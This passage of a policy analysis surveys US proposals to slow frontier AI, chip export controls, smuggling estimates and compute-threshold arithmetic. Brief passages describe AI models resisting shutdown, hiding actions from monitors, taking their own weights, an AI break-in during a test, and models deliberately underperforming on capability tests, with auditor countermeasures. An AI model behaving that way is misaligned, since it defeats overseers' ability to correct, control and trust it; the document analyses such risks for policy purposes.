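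Even if the order was lawful, it could not have paused development. It restricted who could use two finished models, but left Anthropic's American staff free to use them to build the next one. To stop training, the government would need another authority, possibly the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, a much weaker requirement than ordering them to stop.

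The Fable order also shows why companies fear a discretionary power to stop them. It singled out Anthropic, by confidential letter, three months after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* traces the Pentagon's move to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. There is no evidence that this dispute led to the Fable order, but a vague power makes it hard to rule out. Anthropic supports a government power to block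 unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

### A power to order shutdowns

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models, and would let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026.

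According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop at current cloud prices, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chip speed assumed earlier. If the price halved, $100 million would buy twice as much compute, so the limit would loosen as chips got cheaper.

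Officials could issue an order if a model resisted a shutdown command, hid its actions from monitors, gained access to its own weights without permission, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by requiring the company to disable a single capability. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and could later challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. A company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about 15% of daily revenue, which is substantial but less than a full shutdown might cost.

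The bill's emergency powers mostly concern behaviour outside controlled tests, but the incident that prompted the bill, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, happened during a test. One of the models involved was still unreleased. A company could therefore run its most capable system internally for months before the bill clearly applied to it.

Critics doubt the power would help even where it applies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. Speed matters less if the company has already built the switch, as the bill requires, and only needs to be told to use it. Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. That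 could happen, though OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026 while subject to the minimum standards in SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more drastic bill on September 23. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI above a certain level and pause "advanced" development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. The pause has no fixed end date, so a slow or hostile administration could prolong it by failing to set up the department.

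What the bill would prohibit depends largely on its definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from September 3, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this described models already on sale. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' September 23 announcement, limits the definition to systems that exceed humans in most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Neither summary specifies which humans to compare systems with. Today's best models beat an average person at many more tasks than they beat a leading expert, so the choice could make a difference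 of years in when a system first meets the definition.

The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This prohibition could affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. In 2025, some developers already could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, and many ordinary chatbots can be made to deceive someone. Unless the statute or the new department set a threshold for each ability, the prohibition could cover models that millions of people use.

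Companies would have to submit plans before developing a covered model and get approval before deploying it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a stricter first step, in which companies would need government authorisation to develop the model. The department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have its developer disable it. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to operate and the assets involved. The bill was still in committee in November.

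Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China on AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

Casar said that some people in the industry object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. One fear is that companies would move abroad. Rules on release are hard to escape by moving, because a company that wants American or European customers has to follow American or European law wherever it trains its models. A rule on training is easier to escape, since it applies mainly where the chips and staff are. But a frontier developer would need to find tens of thousands of chips elsewhere, relocate its researchers and export its weights, which the US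 government could forbid. Moving would make little sense for a six-month pause but much more for a permanent ban, so the risk of relocation grows with the length of the restriction. A domestic law can do little about foreign companies that are already abroad.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause but wants binding legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei names five elements that a law should contain, which Common Dreams (2026) summarises:

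1. Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it judges unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A powerful new model waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it may help to develop its successor.
5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance the frontier further.

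Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules.

The waiting period would be a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule. On METR's trend, the newest model's horizon would be about 1.5 times that of a model 60 days older, and 1.8 times that of one 90 days older, so researchers would lose some help but not a great deal. The wait would slow development much more if AI built its own successors. If each generation took ten days and needed the previous one's help, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle from 10 days to 70, allowing at most about five generations a year instead of 36.

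Progress could still be very fast at five generations a year. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed waits "too fast" and argues that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Yoon is right if each generation brings a big improvement, since the rule limits how often new models can contribute but not how much better each one may be. The fifth principle would have to limit the size of those improvements, and its strength depends on thresholds that nobody has set.

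Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, warn of regulatory capture. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide evidence from a regulator, but they wouldn't help if the evidence was inconclusive. The regulator would then need a rule for doubtful cases. Approving them would lead to much the same outcome that Westover and Sheffield fear, while refusing them could turn the scheme into the pause that Amodei opposes.

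Anthropic's lobbying gives the objection some support. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with many of the principles but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm. This suggests companies are more likely to use their influence to weaken the rules than to make them so strict that only large companies can comply. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

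### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers more detailed designs. It starts from the claim that the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, although some of the measures might need Congress to act. The restrictions would begin with a simple pause, then limit either compute or the models that researchers use, and eventually cap risk directly. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would do most of the enforcement.

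A government could pause frontier AI development by requiring companies to devote all their compute to running existing models for outside customers, and to leave idle whatever the customers did not need. Auditors would only have to check that no chips were doing anything else, which is much simpler than judging individual experiments. The companies would keep earning money. But they could prepare for the pause by generating large amounts of training data beforehand, and their researchers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, so progress might jump when training resumed. The AI Futures Project treats this as a stopgap.

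**Minimum shares of compute.** A government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company that had been using half its compute for capability research would have to cut that share by a factor of ten. The safety research would probably also produce some useful capability findings. If these are worth another 5% of compute, as in the AI Futures Project's model, the effective cut is fivefold.

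A company could cheat on the 70% by having a friendly "customer" generate training data and sell it back, or by training on records of what real customers did. The proposal would forbid both and rely on whistleblowers as well as auditors to catch violations. A company could cheat on the 25% by labeling capability research as safety work, and the two overlap so much that a regulator could rarely prove it. Requiring companies to publish this work would discourage such cheating, because competitors would get the results of research the company paid for. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best methods out of safety experiments and learn less about their real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a 5% safety share, letting companies keep details such as a model's architecture secret, and raising the share once the system works.

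Another weakness of fixed percentages is that they allow more compute as a company's total grows. If the total tripled every year, 5% of it after two years would equal 45% of what the company has today. The government would have to keep lowering the percentages to hold the pace steady, and the proposal would adjust them based on regular tests of the most capable models. Companies could then train their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors might detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

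**Older models for AI research.** A government could bar companies from using a model to develop new AI until at least nine months after the model finished training. On METR's current trend, time horizons double 2.5 times in nine months, so the newest models would have time horizons almost six times as long as those of the models doing the research. The gap would be smaller if the rule slowed the trend. The public would also get new models before the developers' own researchers could use them for this work, whereas today the researchers get them first. The rule would hinder research little if AI contributes little to it, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule.

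Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Debugging a training program clearly counts, but improving a database that researchers happen to use is a less clear case. If safety research were exempt, companies could relabel other AI research as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would drop the exception if it proved too easy to abuse. The rule would also need to treat a model as new whenever a company trained it further. Otherwise a company could keep improving an "old" model indefinitely.

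**A cap on assessed risk.** Several outside organisations would estimate the chance that a company's operations over the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. The example limit is about 1% a month. It comes from an illustration in which a full-speed transition from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, which regulation could cut to about 40%. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk r, then

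1 − (1 − r)⁵⁴ = 0.40, so r ≈ 0.94%

The calculation assumes the transition still takes 18 months. If pacing stretched it to 30 months, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.57% to give the same total. The AI Futures Project calls 1% "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation, where US rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A limit based on estimated risk would let companies go faster if they became safer, for example by choosing a less efficient method whose reasoning humans can follow. But companies could also try to persuade the assessors to lower their estimates. Nobody has a track record of estimating the chance of an AI takeover, so an assessor who said 0.5% instead of 2% would be hard to prove wrong. A government that wanted to punish a company could exploit the same uncertainty, because a biased estimate could pass for professional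 judgment. A 70% customer share applies equally to every company, and an exemption for a political favourite would be easy to spot. After the Fable order, the risk of political abuse is a strong reason to start with the cruder rules.

The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing no later than the point when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The staff disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but they agree on trying milder versions now, such as a safety share of 5 to 20%, because auditors need practice.

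### The president and the new Congress

President Trump has mostly opposed binding limits. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. At the United Nations in September he said of superintelligence, his term for AI in general, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He sounded more flexible in early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the country opposed "any form of robust regulation".

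The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes hearings and votes on AI more likely. Sanders and Casar had urged their party to prioritise the ban if it won, but the victory doesn't make a ban likely. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A law therefore needs either the president's consent or many Republican votes, which favours proposals that already have sponsors in both parties, such as the Kill Switch Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. All pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

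Congress could also leave the country with fewer rules than it has now. In June the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would stop states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", but would still let them regulate how people use AI (Rozen 2026, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*). SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the only American laws specifically for frontier developers, and a federal law like this could override both. Whether that would be a loss depends on what Congress replaced them with.

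## Can governments limit the chips and data centres that training needs?

Governments can limit who gets advanced AI chips, and the United States has limited China's supply since 2022. China still has far less compute than the United States, even though smugglers had probably supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. But these controls do not slow American companies, and limits on data centres cannot restrict frontier training without also restricting other uses.

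### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for governing AI through compute. Training a frontier model requires a great deal of it, and the amount has doubled about every six months over the past decade. The clusters of chips are large enough to detect. Compute is "excludable", meaning a government can stop someone from getting it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies make the chips.

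Data and algorithms fail most of these tests. An employee who leaves a company can take knowledge of a training method with them, and no government can take the method back once it is public. Anyone with a dataset can copy it at almost no cost. A chip, however, can be in only one place at a time, and a company that wants another has to get it from one of a few factories.

Like better training methods, renting chips abroad weakens the argument, because developers can use the chips without importing them. Many Chinese companies have rented chips this way.

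### The supply chain

Making an AI chip starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the densest patterns, and it does not ship them to China. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips but have them made by others, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. Server makers then build the finished chips into computers for data centres.

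| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments with most power over them | China's main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Older machines it has already bought |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
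| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States and host countries | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent |

The United States appears in every row partly because of its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad that depend on American technology. This lets the US government restrict what a Dutch or Taiwanese company sells to a Chinese one.

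The data centres are concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The five American companies in the last row held an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

A government could not rely on cutting off new chips to restrain those companies. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the arithmetic capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million of these units at the end of 2025. The training run in the earlier example, of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used 50,000 H100s for ten weeks, so the existing stock could carry out about 440 such runs at once. Nvidia alone is expected to add another 23 million units in 2026. Stopping production would end this growth, but developers would still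 have more than enough chips to keep training frontier models, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to control how they use those chips.

### What China may buy

The Commerce Department first restricted all advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. The department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In August the White House announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from such sales. The administration had also dropped Biden-era limits on exports to many other countries in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

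In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the government. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May they had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

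The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so the approved chips amount to roughly as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026. But hardly any reached China. None had shipped by May, and a Commerce official said in July that very few had been delivered. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there.

As of early December 2026, Chinese companies can still buy less advanced chips, which earned Nvidia $2.4 billion in the region in the three months to October. They need an American licence for the H200, and they cannot legally import Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The administration could change much of this without Congress, as it has done repeatedly since 2025.

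### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could generally use a foreign data centre to rent chips it was not allowed to import. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide, and data centres already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

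The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size would take almost 13 years to complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, so the limit is far below what frontier training needs. It still allows a company to run finished models or train small ones.

Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, so a company that hides its ownership could get around the rule, at least for a while. The legal basis is also open to challenge, as it was for the Fable order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule makes a significant exception to the department's guidance on cloud computing.

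### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's compute and about 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

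Two cases account for most of the documented total. Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 80,000 chips, to a front company that sent most of it to China. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 missing, though nobody has proved that they went to China. Trade records add indirect evidence, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

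Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel had nevertheless put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 2026.

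Huang has reasons to play down Nvidia's responsibility, but his account of the supply chain fits the cases above. It also qualifies the claim that chips are easy to count, because Nvidia knows how many it makes but may not know where they are after two or three resales.

Smuggling has greatly weakened the controls but has not defeated them. Even if 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled, they would be about 7% of the world's stock. Many of the known sellers dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands in well-connected clusters.

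### How far the controls have held China back

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI converts both totals into H100-equivalents and gets 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's when measured by computing power.

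Memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* finds that SMIC could make more than enough processor dies for a large domestic market. But CXMT makes little high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign supplies. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times China's domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

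Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Even with only 7% of the largest site's compute, Horinger could complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about six weeks at the chip speed assumed earlier, while Colossus 2 would need three days. Horinger would probably take longer in practice, perhaps much longer, because Huawei's software is less mature. Even so, the example run is larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so China has the hardware to train on that scale. Having less compute mainly means that Chinese companies can run fewer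 experiments, serve fewer customers and attempt fewer very large runs.

Chinese developers are also learning to use domestic chips. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. This is inference, which is easier to move to new hardware than training. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has gone further and trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips matched the average Huawei chip of 2026, they would equal about 29,000 H100s and could complete the example run in roughly four months. Judging by this arithmetic alone, the claim is plausible.

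### Do controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls argue that restricting exports keeps China short of compute for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That looks exaggerated, since on Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match all of Nvidia's 2026 shipments.

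Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. If Tencent can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Huang argued in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. Nvidia stands to gain from looser rules, but China AI Dispatch's newsletter *The Harder Half* makes a similar point about Meituan. The controls were meant to prevent large-scale training, but the delivery company now says it can do it without imported chips.

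The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that China will favour domestic chips whatever the United States does, so American sales would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese production. Events since 2025 mostly support this. After the United States allowed H20 chip sales to China again, China restricted them. Chinese regulators have also told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Earlier American controls may have helped persuade China to favour domestic chips, but lifting them now would probably not reverse that policy.

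The self-sufficiency argument is also much weaker against controls on equipment than against controls on finished chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, and a ban on EUV machines likewise gives Chinese toolmakers customers, but the equipment ban leaves Huawei with worse chips until those toolmakers succeed. Epoch AI does not expect that before 2030, and forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least then. The controls therefore seem to have both strengthened China's determination to make its own chips and reduced the number it can make this decade.

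### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon turn parts of this policy into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three chip bills will probably become law, but as of December 5 it had not voted on the final package. Anger over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, helped the bills advance.

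The AI Overwatch Act would ban companies from selling chips of Blackwell quality or better to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the updated version as permanent. Either way, the president could no longer permit such sales at will. The bill also covers remote access, which would give the November rule a stronger legal basis.

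**The MATCH Act** would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. Existing controls focus on individual factories, so a Chinese company can buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced one. The bill would apply to whole companies and their affiliates, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). As introduced in April, it gave allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies. Lawmakers have since softened the bill's ban on servicing machines already in China, so ASML and others could service them with American permission. Servicing matters because China's chipmakers depend on the machines they have, which need regular maintenance.

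The Chip Security Act would require companies to be able to tell whether exported chips have been diverted. A House committee passed it 42–0 in March. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic inspections and electronic location checks. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the bill does not require tracking technology or a remote off switch.

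An electronic location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the time this takes. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, then

distance ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not anywhere in China. In practice the limit is shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly.

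A delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so a fast answer is good evidence of where the chip is, provided that nobody has extracted its key. A slow or missing answer proves little by itself, but it can help inspectors choose which chips to examine. The check can expose smuggling, but it cannot show whether someone is training a frontier model because it does not detect what the chip is computing.

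The industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia's own staff told him they could do the tracking. On November 30 Nvidia, the largest supplier, announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Tracking chips that smugglers have already moved would be harder, because their owners have no reason to install the software.

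### Limits on data centres

Governments can also restrict data centres, which need land, planning permission and a grid connection. Local authorities or utilities can refuse any of these. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began again on a small scale in 2022. In the meantime, many developers built across the border in Malaysia. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents opposed a large project.

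These measures usually respond to worries about electricity bills, water and noise, and they have considerable public support. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Federal policy is moving the other way. On December 3 President Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and makes it harder to challenge them in court. Neenan (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that new data centres will have to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own power supply. This requirement protects other customers but does not cap the size of a data centre.

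A moratorium is a poor way to restrict frontier training because it applies to data centres whatever their use. A planning officer can see how much power a site will draw, but not whether its chips will train a frontier model or do other work, such as forecasting the weather. A limit on the size of each site would be somewhat more selective. At Horinger's rate of power use, 50,000 H100-equivalents need about 105 megawatts, far more than a small data centre draws. But such a limit would also catch large cloud sites that do no frontier training, and a developer could still spread a training run over several smaller sites, though less efficiently.

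A moratorium also takes effect slowly. Buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, so a ban on new projects there would have reduced capacity only after the ones under way were finished. Companies would go on training models at existing sites. As computing became scarcer, its price would rise, and the richest AI companies could outbid universities and small firms for what was left. A local moratorium might hardly slow frontier training, because developers can build in another state. A national one would slow it eventually, but probably after making computing more expensive for everyone else.

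Governments could target frontier training better by regulating access to large clusters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify a government before a very large training run, and data centres check for that notification before providing the chips. Smaller users would not have to do anything. The system would need reliable records of where the large clusters are, and some governments have started to collect this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

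## How long would a limit on training compute hold progress back?

If methods keep improving at the rate Epoch AI thinks most likely, a strict limit on training compute would keep new models below today's best for two or three years. Other estimates of that rate imply anywhere from about one year to almost six. The limit might also change the rate. Developers could find fewer improvements if they couldn't train bigger models, or they could find more if AI systems did most of the research.

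### How a fixed limit loses force

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Training the two models took about the same amount of compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A law that limited training to that amount of compute would have allowed both.

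If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a run at the limit C in t years' time will match a run today of

C × g^t

Let F be the compute behind today's best models. Models trained at the limit will catch up with them after

t = ln(F / C) / ln g years

One draft treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, so under that limit F is 500 times C. But Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the table also shows the result for F = 10²⁶.

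| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years to match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Years to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The values 3 and 60 are the ends of the range Barnett cites. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

A limit ten times lower would hold progress back for only one more year if g is 10, and about two more if g is 3. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to divide the limit by g every year, and would soon have to supervise very small amounts of hardware. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1,000 chips for a month at the chip speed assumed earlier. If g is 10, developers could reach the same capability in a month with ten chips after two years and with a single chip after three. If g is 3, they would need a little over six years to get down to one chip.

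The limit would still slow progress after capped models had caught up with today's best. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a limit would end that growth. Suppose g is 10 with or without the limit. Five years after the limit took effect, capped models would be as capable as unrestricted models would have been after about 16 months, so the delay would have grown from 2.7 years to about 3.6.

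### Why estimates of the rate differ so much

Researchers usually estimate g by comparing existing models and working out how much less compute the later ones took to reach the same test score. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy after a few years, so there are few models to compare.

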